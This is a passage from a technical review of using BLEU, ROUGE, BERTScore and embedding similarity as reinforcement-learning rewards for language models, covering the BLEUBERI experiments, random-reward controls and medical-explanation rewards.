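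ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with human preferences about as often as BLEU when all three used a single Claude reference. Combining BLEU with a reward model gave higher agreement than either alone. Chang and colleagues standardised each score across all examples, much as GRPO does within a group, then averaged the two. They interpret the gain as a sign that the scores respond to different aspects of a response. There might also be a simpler explanation, since averaging two noisy measurements usually helps when their errors are partly independent.

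### Results by type of task

To compare tasks, Chang and colleagues scored 18,219 Arena pairs using one Claude reference each and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sort the prompts into six groups. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing (about 4,200 pairs) and code (about 2,100), but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning (about 3,000).

They attribute the weakness mainly to correct answers that are written differently from the reference. A response that ends with "x = 1/2" gets no credit for its last term if the reference has "x = 0.5". High scores for wrong answers are probably a problem too, because a solution can follow the reference for ten lines and then get the final number wrong. Few people would need BLEU for mathematics, though, because verifiers are available there more often than in other domains. The multilingual group had only 278 pairs, too few to say much about other languages.

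### Earlier studies of long answers

These results were surprising because earlier work on long-form question answering had found overlap metrics nearly worthless. Mohit Iyyer co-wrote both the BLEU study and two of the papers most critical of these metrics.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and it topped a public leaderboard that used ROUGE-L. They then tested two methods that made no attempt to answer the question. One copied the question five times, and the other returned an answer to a random question from the training set. On the validation questions, the copied question scored 20.0 and the random answer 16.2, while two systems that looked up relevant documents before answering scored 16.1 and 18.5.

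Their own system scored 24.4, higher than the 21.2 that the longest human answer scored against the other human answers. Yet volunteers who compared the system's answers with those human answers preferred the human ones 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. The volunteers said afterwards that both answers were often fluent, but one would eventually drift off topic.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, tested 12 metrics against several sets of human judgments. They paid experts in seven fields to compare answers, and added comparisons from Krishna and colleagues and from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources. They also trained their own scorers on the WebGPT comparisons. The table includes one of these scorers, built on a small model called Longformer.

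| Pairs | Longer answer | ROUGE | BERTScore | Trained scorer | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgments | 68% | 58% | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 52% | 53% | 57% | 62% | 73% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 57% | 53% | 51% | 59% | 73% |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 61% | 43% | 46% | 60% | not given |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 48% | 52% | 61% | 62% | not given |

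ROUGE never agrees with human preferences much more often than chance, and in one row it agrees less often. Its best result, 58%, comes from only 109 pairs and could easily be due to chance. BERTScore is less consistent but hardly better overall. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of 2,079 answers and found that style, length and question type all bias the metrics.

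### Whether better references explain the difference

The results probably differ because the older studies used Reddit answers as references, while Chang and colleagues used answers from strong models. Both sets of results give this some support. On Arena pairs, changing who wrote the references changed agreement by more than 11 points. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study preferred GPT-3's answer to a highly upvoted human answer 61.8% of the time. If the references are often worse than the responses being scored, similarity to them is weak evidence of quality.

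But reference quality doesn't fully explain the older results. In the comparisons from Krishna and colleagues, people chose the human answer over the model's 81% of the time. The references were also human answers, the kind of text people preferred, yet ROUGE matched their choices only 43% of the time. One likely reason is that Reddit users can read the existing answers before they write, and may deliberately say something different, so two good answers to the same question could overlap very little. A chatbot's reference is more likely to take the standard approach and lay it out as another chatbot would. So synthetic references may do better partly because they are typical, in addition to being good.

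The pairs also seem to have been harder. On the WebGPT pairs of model answers, the trained scorer and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with roughly 6 billion parameters both reached only 59%. Neither uses a reference, so bad references can't be the cause of their low scores. Both were older and weaker than the reward models Chang and colleagues used, which may account for some of the gap. Even the references from the 0.5B model gave 60.9% on Arena pairs, more than ROUGE achieved with human references in any row of the table.

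Better references therefore probably explain much of the difference, but not all of it. Neither study scored the older pairs against strong synthetic references, or the Arena pairs against human ones, which would be a cleaner test.

The closest recent evidence is *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), which returned to human references with newer models. The researchers had five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 questions from the forum AskReddit in under 50 words each, and scored each answer against every direct human reply. As a control, they scored the same replies against an answer to a different question. Single-word BLEU averaged between 21.1 and 22.6 for the five models and about 16.6 for the mismatched answers, so the score clearly separated relevant answers from irrelevant ones.

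Single-word BLEU hardly distinguished the models, with a largest difference between any two of under 0.14 standard deviations. ROUGE-L produced a gap of 0.40, but the two models with the highest ROUGE-L also gave the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words against 27 to 33 for the rest. BERTScore's precision seemed to do better, with a gap of 0.63, but the gap fell to 0.09 when Krishnappa and colleagues controlled for length.

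They conclude that the metrics are at fault. That may be too harsh, because three LLM judges also found only small differences between the five models, so the models may have been about equally good. The study also didn't ask people which answers they preferred. Still, GRPO requires ranking several relevant answers from the same model, which is much harder than spotting an answer to the wrong question.

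### From fixed pairs to a trained policy

All of these agreement rates come from pre-existing responses. In training, the score ranks only the current policy's rollouts, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may therefore be misleading. An Arena pair comes from two different chatbots, one of which may have ignored the requested format or misunderstood the question. Rollouts from one policy tend to resemble each other, so fewer pairs are easy to rank.

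Agreement can also fall as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labelers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from a supervised model, but on only about 50% when they came from a model trained on human feedback. They hadn't trained that model on ROUGE, so the drop didn't come from optimizing against the metric. Presumably the better model no longer made the kinds of mistakes that word overlap can detect. Something similar could happen with BLEU. The Arena responses came from 2023 chatbots and the best references from models released up to two years later, so a response closer to the reference was usually better. This might not hold for a policy nearly as good as the model that wrote the reference.

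Training on the score adds another problem, because it favours any text that scores highly, including kinds that the test pairs never contained. Krishna and colleagues got a respectable ROUGE-L score by repeating the question five times, but a study of chatbot responses would not reveal this weakness because chatbots don't normally answer that way. Reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses without anyone looking for them, as it did with the 2017 summarisation model, whose ROUGE score rose while its readability fell sharply.

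An agreement rate also doesn't show how far apart the responses' scores are or whether the errors are random or systematic, both of which matter for GRPO. For example, two metrics might each get 26% of pairs wrong, but one errs at random while the other nearly always errs in favour of responses with headings. Only the second would train the policy to add headings.

For learned reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how well accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the results of optimising against the model. More accurate reward models tended to give better results, but models with similar accuracy could give very different ones. The link was also weaker for PPO than for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of several responses. There is much less evidence for BLEU. Across five reference models, Chang and colleagues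 found a correlation of 0.34 between BLEU's agreement with users and the quality of the policy trained on each model's references. They call this moderately strong, but with only five data points it could easily be due to chance.

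## BLEU as the training reward for instruction following

Chang and colleagues found that BLEU ranked chatbot answers nearly as well as reward models did, then used it to train three models. Their method, BLEUBERI, selects the prompts on which a model's own answers score worst and runs GRPO on them with BLEU as the reward. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a learned reward model and with SFT, and two of them with random rewards.

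### Choosing the prompts

The prompts come from the Tulu 3 mixture, a public collection of 939,000 prompts with reference answers from 18 sources. Chang and colleagues kept five sources of general instructions, removed non-English text and any prompts or answers shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 512, and sampled 50,000 prompts from what remained. Most are writing tasks, which suit BLEU because writing was one of the areas where it had come closest to the reward models. People wrote 45.2% of the reference answers, which matches the combined share of FLAN v2 (older language-processing datasets recast as instructions), No Robots and OpenAssistant. Language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

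The base model then answered every prompt, and Chang and colleagues kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores. A low score can mean the model answered badly, or answered well but in different words from the reference. Bad answers are probably common at this stage. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for four headlines about a discovery in bio-energy, and the base Qwen2.5-7B produces a programming exercise about counting fruit, with some Korean mixed in. Even a crude measure of word overlap will score that below a reply with four headlines.

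Training made one pass over the 5,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per rollout. The reward was each rollout's BLEU score against the single Tulu 3 reference. The runs with a learned reward model used the same prompts and took their rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model in the agreement study. (The 27-billion-parameter one needed more computing power than Chang and colleagues had.)

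Llama-3.1-8B could barely handle chat-style prompts, so Chang and colleagues first ran SFT on it for one pass over the whole pool of 50,000. The Llama "base" model in their results has therefore already been trained on every reference answer that the later runs use. They tried the same step on the Qwen models, but it made the GRPO results worse.

### Benchmark results

Chang and colleagues tested the models on four sets of prompts: MT-Bench (80 questions with follow-ups), two versions of ArenaHard (500 difficult user queries each) and WildBench (1,024 real user queries). An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded all the answers. The table gives the plain average of the four scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

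| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's instruct model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU comes fairly close to the reward model. On the 7B model, its average score is 1.3 points lower, and the whole gap comes from MT-Bench, where the reward model scores 76.8 and BLEU scores 70.8. MT-Bench has the fewest questions but counts for a quarter of the average. On the other three benchmarks, the two are within 0.6 points of each other. The reward model's lead on the 3B model is more convincing because it is ahead on all four benchmarks. On Llama, BLEU is slightly ahead.

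None of these runs reached the level of the developers' own instruct models, which went through much more extensive post-training.

It's hard to know how many of these gaps are real, because Chang and colleagues give one score per setting, without error bars. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the 7B model scored 45.3 when trained with BLEU and 44.1 when trained with the reward model, which reverses their order. Differences of a point or so in these averages probably don't mean much.

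Choosing the prompts by their BLEU scores might have put the reward model at a disadvantage. To check, Chang and colleagues also used the reward model to train on the 5,000 prompts where it gave the base models their lowest scores. The averages were about the same as before, at 45.8 for the 7B model and 35.4 for the 3B, and they conclude that the choice of prompts makes little difference when training with a reward model. They don't discuss the result for Llama, which fell from 31.6 to 27.8, below its starting point of 29.1.

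They acknowledge several limits. They trained models of only two rough sizes, used a moderately large pool of prompts, and relied almost entirely on BLEU. They didn't study larger models, more data or longer training, and they didn't tune the settings for each method. They also repeat their doubts about mathematics and multilingual tasks. The prompt pool did little to test either, since it was all in English and consisted mostly of writing tasks.

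### The random-reward control

There was good reason to test a random reward with Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards, and the model's accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. If Qwen models improve whatever the reward is, a gain from training with BLEU is not evidence that BLEU is a good reward.

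The control favors BLEU on the 7B model, where random rewards raised the average by 1 point and BLEU raised it by 10.3. The evidence is weaker for the 3B model, where BLEU raised the average by 3.7 points and random rewards lowered it by 4.3. Training with an uninformative reward can thus change the 3B model's score by more than BLEU did, although in the opposite direction.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models with random rewards on arithmetic problems. In one experiment, they trained a partly pretrained 7-billion-parameter model 16 times. The best run raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average. A single run with random rewards will therefore usually not show such an effect. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the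 starting model and on the instructions in the prompt.

Chang and colleagues may have seen no benefit from random rewards partly because of their training settings, and not only because instruction following differs from mathematics. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which they found can amplify behaviour the model already favours. Chang and colleagues' 5,000 prompts produced 40,000 rollouts, and their 1,250 updates with 32 rollouts each also come to 40,000. Each rollout therefore seems to have been used in only one update, in which case clipping had no effect.

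To judge BLEU, though, it is enough that random rewards did not help in this setup. A second group got similar results on instruction following. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards raised the averages of the same two Qwen models by 1.4 points or less. BLEU's gain on the 7B model is therefore very unlikely to be a side effect of running GRPO. More runs would be needed to say the same confidently of the 3B model, and there is no control for Llama.

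### SFT with the same number of updates

In the main comparison, GRPO with a BLEU reward scores 4.6 points higher than one pass of SFT on the 7B model and 1.6 higher on the 3B, but 1 point lower on Llama. GRPO makes eight times as many updates as one pass of SFT, so Chang and colleagues also trained SFT models for 1,250 updates, the same number as GRPO. That is eight passes over the 5,000 prompts at the batch size they report, though they say nine. Both methods then learn from about 40,000 responses, but GRPO gets eight different rollouts for each prompt while SFT repeats the same reference eight times.

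The extra passes raised SFT to 45.8 on the 7B model and 37.7 on the 3B, ahead of BLEU by 1.2 and 3.9 points. On Llama, SFT scored 32.1, close to BLEU's 32.2. On individual benchmarks, the longer SFT beat BLEU in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama on MT-Bench, where SFT fell from 56.8 after one pass to 51.9. The drop may be due to overfitting, since Llama had already been trained on those references once before either run began.

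Chang and colleagues describe BLEU as "largely competitive" with the longer SFT, which is fair for two of the three models. But the result removes the main evidence that reinforcement learning on BLEU adds anything beyond training on the references, because training on them directly for longer apparently gives the same benchmark scores or better ones. The 3B model also did better with the longer SFT than with the learned reward model.

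BLEU could still have some advantages over SFT. Neither method's settings were tuned, and SFT used a learning rate five times as high as GRPO's, so tuning might change which one scores higher. BLEU may also need fewer references. The 7B model trained with BLEU on only the 1,000 hardest prompts scored 45.3, about the same as SFT after eight passes over 5,000 prompts. If that run also made a single pass, it took 250 updates. Chang and colleagues don't report an SFT run on the same 1,000 prompts, which would show whether the result comes from BLEU or from the choice of prompts.

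Other groups disagree about whether reinforcement learning beats SFT. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, training with a BLEU reward did worse than SFT on the same prompts. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, found that reinforcement learning beat SFT on most benchmarks. They used references from Tulu 3, but their reward was embedding similarity instead of BLEU.

Across the four benchmarks, the 7B model trained with SFT wrote longer answers than the models trained with BLEU or the reward model, averaging 947 tokens compared with 686 and 554, respectively. Its answers were also more repetitive. No reference in the pool was longer than 512 tokens, so the SFT model probably rambled on some prompts. However, these figures appear to come from the version trained for one pass over the data, and eight passes might have taught it to end its answers sooner.

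### Which prompts, references and rewards work best

Chang and colleagues ran their smaller experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts each, and the choice of prompts made a large difference. Training with BLEU on the hardest 1,000 prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for a random set, 38.8 for a medium-difficulty set, and 33.4 for the easiest. The base model averaged 34.3, so training on the easiest prompts made it slightly worse, although they write that BLEU improved on the base model in every case.

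Easy prompts plausibly teach little because the model's answers already resemble the references, so the differences within a group are more likely to be in phrasing. On hard prompts, some rollouts may answer the question while others go off topic, and BLEU separates those well. If this is the explanation, much of what the policy learns is to do what the prompt asks, which a base model often fails to do. This would also explain why a reward as simple as BLEU can perform nearly as well as a learned one. A model that already answers every prompt sensibly would gain less from this training.

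The source of the references mattered as well:

| Source of references | Average length in tokens | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | not given | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | not given | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not given | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

The five sources were Tulu 3 and the four commercial models. Adding references had raised BLEU's agreement with human preferences, but training with references from all five sources did no better than training with the Tulu 3 references alone. The strength of the model that wrote the references also didn't matter much, since references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did almost as well as Claude's.

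Gemini's references were the clear failure, leaving the average score unchanged. Scores rose 10 points on WildBench but fell on MT-Bench and the first version of ArenaHard. Length is the likely cause. The references averaged about 670 tokens, but rollouts were capped at 512, so the policy could not match the reference's length on a typical prompt.

The brevity penalty then has a bad effect. Take a rollout of length $c$ that is shorter than its reference of length $r$, and suppose the policy adds words that match nothing. The number of matches stays the same, so each precision falls roughly in proportion to $1/c$, while the penalty $e^{1-r/c}$ becomes less severe. Apart from a constant,

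$$\log \text{BLEU} \approx 1 - \frac{r}{c} - \log c, \qquad \frac{d \log \text{BLEU}}{dc} \approx \frac{r - c}{c^2}.$$

The derivative is positive whenever $c < r$, so extra words raise a rollout's score until it is as long as its reference, even if none of them match. With a 670-token reference, padding a 400-token rollout to 512 tokens with filler raises BLEU by about 13%. This reward encourages a policy to keep writing until the program cuts it off and does little to teach it to finish an answer. Chang and colleagues don't examine whether this happened, but it fits the results better than any weakness in Gemini's answers. Using references well under the length limit should avoid most of the problem.

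Other similarity scores worked about as well as BLEU. With the same five references, BERTScore gave 44.2, the same as BLEU, and a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. Averaging BLEU with the 8B reward model gave 43.9, less than BLEU alone, even though this combination had agreed with human preferences on fixed pairs more often than either score did by itself.

Chang and colleagues also tried making the model reason before answering, as *DeepSeek-R1* had done for mathematics. They used a system prompt to request reasoning and an answer in separate marked sections, added a second reward for following that format, and applied BLEU only to the answer. The average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, and the score on the newer ArenaHard fell from 13.3 to 2.7. They point to earlier work in which reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. The experiment also doubled the length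 limit and halved the batch size, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

### Factual accuracy

Word overlap cannot check a fact, so one might expect a policy trained on BLEU to become less accurate. Chang and colleagues tested this on the 7B models with VeriScore, an automatic method that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. The precision $P$ is the share of claims that the search results support. The recall $R$ is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, a typical number for that set of questions, with a maximum of 1. The final score combines the two as

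$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The table gives this score, with precision in brackets.

| Questions | SFT | 8B reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200 questions, $K = 4$) | 45.0 (57.2) | 60.7 (56.0) | 60.5 (63.9) |
| LongFact (100 questions, $K = 32$) | 81.6 (82.6) | 87.0 (81.6) | 89.0 (84.9) |
| AskHistorians (100 questions, $K = 21$) | 51.4 (48.4) | 50.5 (45.0) | 54.2 (49.4) |

BLEU has the highest precision on all three sets. The reward model ties with it overall on FreshQA by writing nearly twice as much (234 tokens per answer against 125), which yields more supported claims but also more unsupported ones. SFT scores low there partly because of the formula, which gives a correct answer with a single claim a recall of only 1/4 when $K$ is 4, and therefore a score of 0.40.

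BLEU's lead may come from the names and dates in the references, which the reward model did not receive. But the differences on LongFact and AskHistorians are only a few points, measured on 100 questions each.

VeriScore also credits individual statements even when the answer to the question is wrong. One FreshQA question asks the age of the oldest living person. All three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and gave the wrong date of birth for her. The BLEU model's answer still earned credit for safe statements, such as that she had lived through both world wars. VeriScore also accepted a claim that she lived through the Great Depression but rejected the same claim in slightly different words. The results are decent evidence that BLEU does not make a policy less truthful than the alternatives do, but weaker evidence that it makes a policy more truthful.

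### Creative writing and human judgments

Training with BLEU doesn't seem to lower the quality of individual stories or poems, even though it trains towards a single reference and creative prompts have many good answers. On WildBench's creative prompts, the 7B model scored 66.7 with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with one pass of SFT. In the same order, the 3B model scored 58.4, 61.5 and 54.1, and Llama scored 66.4, 63.3 and 66.8. These scores don't measure variety, because each model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing its most probable next token, so a policy that produced much the same story every time could still score well.

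To check the LLM judge against human judgment, Chang and colleagues compared the 7B models trained with BLEU and with the reward model on 120 prompts, 30 from each benchmark. Two annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie, without knowing which model had written each answer. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't helped set up the comparison or seen any of the answers before.

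Two annotators each compared 120 pairs of answers. One rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good, but "at least as good" includes ties. The annotators preferred the reward model's answer outright 39 and 57 times, or 96 in total, so the other 144 judgments were ties or wins for BLEU. At least one annotator declared a tie in 57 pairs, so BLEU won outright at most 87 times. The reward model therefore had at least 9 more outright wins than BLEU, and more if both annotators declared a tie on any pair.

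The two annotators often disagreed. On the 63 pairs where both had a preference, they chose the same answer about two times in three, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With judgments this noisy, 120 pairs are enough to rule out a collapse in quality like that of the 2017 summarisation model, but too few to distinguish a tie from a modest lead for the reward model.

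### "Certainly!"

After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way. After training with the reward model instead, the 3B and 7B models began with "Sure!" 70.6% and 35.2% of the time. Both openers are rare in the Qwen base models and in every version of Llama. Chang and colleagues had to delete these openers from many answers before showing them to annotators.

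Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from Qwen's pretraining. They think this probably isn't reward exploitation, though it looks like it, because "Certainly!" appears in fewer than 1% of the Tulu 3 references, so a policy could rarely earn BLEU by matching it.

Their reason rules out the most obvious kind of exploitation, though not quite every kind. By the formula above, any extra words raise the score of a rollout that is shorter than its reference. If the reference has 300 tokens and the rollout 200, adding "Certainly!" as two unmatched tokens raises BLEU by about 0.5%. This gain is much smaller than the usual differences between eight separately sampled answers, and any other two unmatched tokens would raise the score as much, so it can't explain why this particular word spread.

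Other studies support the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies existing habits. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that when small models had learned several answer formats in pretraining, reinforcement learning made one format dominant. In one case, the dominant format had initially been less accurate than a competing format. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that a model's choice of first token is more concentrated after GRPO than after SFT.

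BLEU may also reward the opener indirectly, by rewarding the text that follows it. A base model is trained on all kinds of text, and a reply that starts with "Certainly!" is likely to continue as an assistant's answer rather than as, say, a programming exercise about fruit. Such answers overlap more with the references, so GRPO would reinforce the whole rollout, including the opener, even though the word itself matches nothing. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. Reinforcement learning changed the model's probabilities most at the first two tokens of a response, and giving a Qwen model the right opening, without training it, raised its accuracy as much as about 50 training steps did. Chang and colleagues could test this explanation by making the base model begin with "Certainly!" and measuring how much its BLEU score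 rises.

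## Embedding similarity as a reward for medical answers and explanations

For many medical exam questions, a program can check the short answer but not the longer explanation. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer and explain questions from the entrance exam for Italian medical schools, and used embedding similarity to score its explanations.

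The exam consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logic. Pappone and colleagues used questions from 2011 to 2024, each with a tutor's step-by-step explanation as the reference. They started from an Italian version of a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They continued its pretraining on about 4 million tokens of textbooks and lecture notes, then ran SFT on the questions and explanations, and finally ran GRPO for 1,000 updates with six rollouts per prompt.

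The reward was the sum of four terms. A rollout got 1 point if its final answer exactly matched the correct one, 1 point if it put its explanation and answer in the required tags, and a bonus if it contained a non-empty block of reasoning. The fourth term measured how similar the rollout's explanation was to the tutor's, using an embedding model with 600 million parameters.

### Centring the cosine

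Exam explanations tend to resemble each other, so the cosine between two of them is high even when they concern different questions. To correct for this, Pappone and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a random sample from their dataset and subtracted each rollout's similarity to that average. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the rollout's vector, $\mathbf{v}$ the reference's and $\mathbf{m}$ the average, the similarity term is

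$$r = 4\,\big[\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) - \cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{m})\big].$$

Because $\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{m})$ differs between rollouts, subtracting it can change their ranking. Suppose a vague explanation has a cosine of 0.86 with the reference and 0.84 with the average, while a more specific one has 0.85 and 0.75. The plain cosine is slightly higher for the vague explanation, but the centred score is much higher for the specific one, at 0.40 compared with 0.08.

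An exact copy of the reference doesn't get the highest possible score under this formula, which the paper doesn't discuss. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the term equals $4\,\mathbf{u} \cdot (\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{m})$, which is largest when $\mathbf{u}$ points in the direction of $\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{m}$. If the reference's cosine with the average is 0.8, a copy scores 0.8, but the maximum is about 2.5. Real explanations probably never get near that, since Pappone and colleagues found that scores stayed roughly between 0 and 1. Still, a policy can raise this reward by making its explanations less typical, as well as by making them more like the tutor's.

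The factor of 4 spreads the scores over about the same range as the other terms, which gives similarity more weight in the sum.

The similarity term's effect also depends on the group. Suppose six rollouts have similarity scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and all have the right answer and format. A difference of 0.1 in similarity then changes the advantage by 1.22. If only the first three have the right answer, the same difference changes it by 0.20, and every right answer gets a higher advantage than every wrong one. The similarity term therefore has the most influence on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. When all the answers are wrong, it rewards those whose explanations most resemble the correct one.

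### Which explanations the LLM judges preferred

Three LLM judges compared pairs of explanations without knowing which model had written them, and Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The last column below shows the win rates implied by the rating gaps on the usual Elo scale.

| Training | Elo rating | Expected win rate of the embedding reward against it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, embedding similarity | 1554 | – |
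| GRPO, embedding similarity plus ROUGE-L | 1542 | 52% |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507 | 57% |
| Continued pretraining only | 1504 | 57% |
| Continued pretraining and SFT | 1485 | 60% |
| GRPO, LLM judge | 1481 | 60% |
| Baseline | 1467 | 62% |

The embedding reward scored highest, but by modest margins. It would win about 57 of 100 comparisons against the ROUGE-L reward. Adding ROUGE-L to it lowered the rating by 12 points, too little to support the paper's conclusion that mixing the two is counter-productive. ROUGE-L alone recovered little more than the 19 points lost during SFT.

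Accuracy was almost identical for the three main rewards, at 0.581 with embedding similarity and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the LLM judge, compared with 0.465 for the baseline. This is expected because every GRPO run also rewarded the correct answer. Any advantage of embedding similarity must therefore be in the explanations. The paper has no run with only the answer, format and reasoning terms, so it's unclear how much of the 70-point gain over SFT came from the similarity term.

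Training with an LLM judge did surprisingly badly, given that LLM judges also did the grading. Pappone and colleagues found that its results varied more between runs, and concluded that LLM-judge rewards are less stable in their setup. They give few details of the judge, and the choice of judge can matter a lot. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025), replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the training judge raised a 7B model's accuracy on short medical answers from 30.4% to 43.2%.

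No tutor or student rated the explanations. The judges might all favor a style of explanation that people find less helpful, and the experiment could not detect this. The test questions were also narrower than the exam, covering only logic, mathematics and physics. They come from a benchmark for the same exam, and the training data covered all three subjects, although Pappone and colleagues describe the questions as out of domain. The experiment used one starting model and one dataset, so the result is only a promising sign that embeddings can beat ROUGE-L for explanations.

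### Comparing the reasoning step by step

A single vector for a whole explanation captures little about the order of its steps. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, embedded each reasoning step separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about medical images. Two larger models wrote the reference reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 checked each step and discarded the bad ones.

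Their reward uses dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences of different lengths. It pairs the rollout's steps with the reference's steps in order, allowing one step to pair with several, and finds the alignment with the smallest total distance $D$. For a reference with $m$ steps, the reward is

$$r = \exp(-D/m).$$

If the vectors have length 1, two steps with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. A rollout scores 0.53 if it has as many steps as the reference and each is 0.63 from its matching step. If it states every step twice, in slightly different words that are equally close to the reference step, $D$ doubles and the score falls to 0.28. The formula therefore penalises padding, which a cosine between whole texts may not. It also penalises reasoning that reaches the right answer through different steps.

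Gulluk and Gevaert included the comparison missing from the Italian study. With rewards for format and an exact answer, mean accuracy on six datasets was 0.659. Adding the step-by-step term raised it to 0.689, with gains of 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points on the individual datasets. This is better evidence that adding similarity to a verifiable reward helps, since the answers became more accurate and the result didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

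The other control, a reward for format alone, left mean accuracy at about 0.59, the same as after SFT, but raised accuracy on one dataset by 13 points and lowered it on another by 10. Large changes on single datasets can therefore have little to do with whether a reward measures medical reasoning. The consistent gain across all six datasets is more convincing than the gain on any one of them.

The exact-answer term is still important because matching the reference steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a heart looks normal in size. Most of the ten reference steps describe the X-ray in general terms or explain how to measure a heart, so a rollout could match nearly all of them while reaching the opposite conclusion.

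### Short open answers

Some medical datasets have open questions with very short answers. In *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reference answers averaged about five tokens, and the reward combined single-word BLEU, single-word ROUGE and BERTScore. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) uses the same three scores in fixed proportions, with a biomedical language model supplying the vectors for BERTScore:

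$$r = 0.25\,(\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{BLEU-1}) + 0.5\,\text{BERTScore}.$$

Word overlap is often zero for short answers. "Heart attack" shares no word with "myocardial infarction", so in a reward that combines word overlap with BERTScore, any credit has to come from BERTScore. *RARL* (2025) uses BERTScore without word overlap for open questions, alongside separate rewards for format, length and reasoning.

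None of these mixtures reliably separates a synonym from a dangerous error. Suppose BERTScore gives 0.8 to "heart attack" against "myocardial infarction", and 0.9 to "left lung" against "right lung". The formula above then gives the correct synonym 0.40 and the wrong lung 0.70, so the answer with one wrong word scores higher, as in the museum example. GRPO would never compare these two answers, because they belong to different questions, but a group of rollouts for one question could easily contain both a correct synonym and an answer with one wrong word.

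In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on a mix of multiple-choice, numerical and open questions. They first tried BLEU for the open questions and found that it gave low scores to short correct answers. One reference was a 20-word sentence giving the ratio of a fetus's weight to the placenta's as about 6:1. The model answered with just the ratio, typed as "6:01", and scored 0.01. Even a correctly typed "6:1" would have scored almost nothing, because BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by nearly zero when a one-word answer is compared with a 20-word reference.

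They switched to the average of ROUGE-L and an exact-match score, and turned it into a reward of 1 if it exceeded 50 out of 100 and −1 if it didn't. ROUGE-L doesn't solve the problem in their own example, since it would give "6:1" only about 10 out of 100. But the combination did better than either score alone in their tests of the 3B model:

| Reward for open answers | ROUGE-L on test questions | Exact-match score on test questions |
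|---|---|---|
| None (the instruct model before training) | 17.2 | 52.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.3 | 61.5 |
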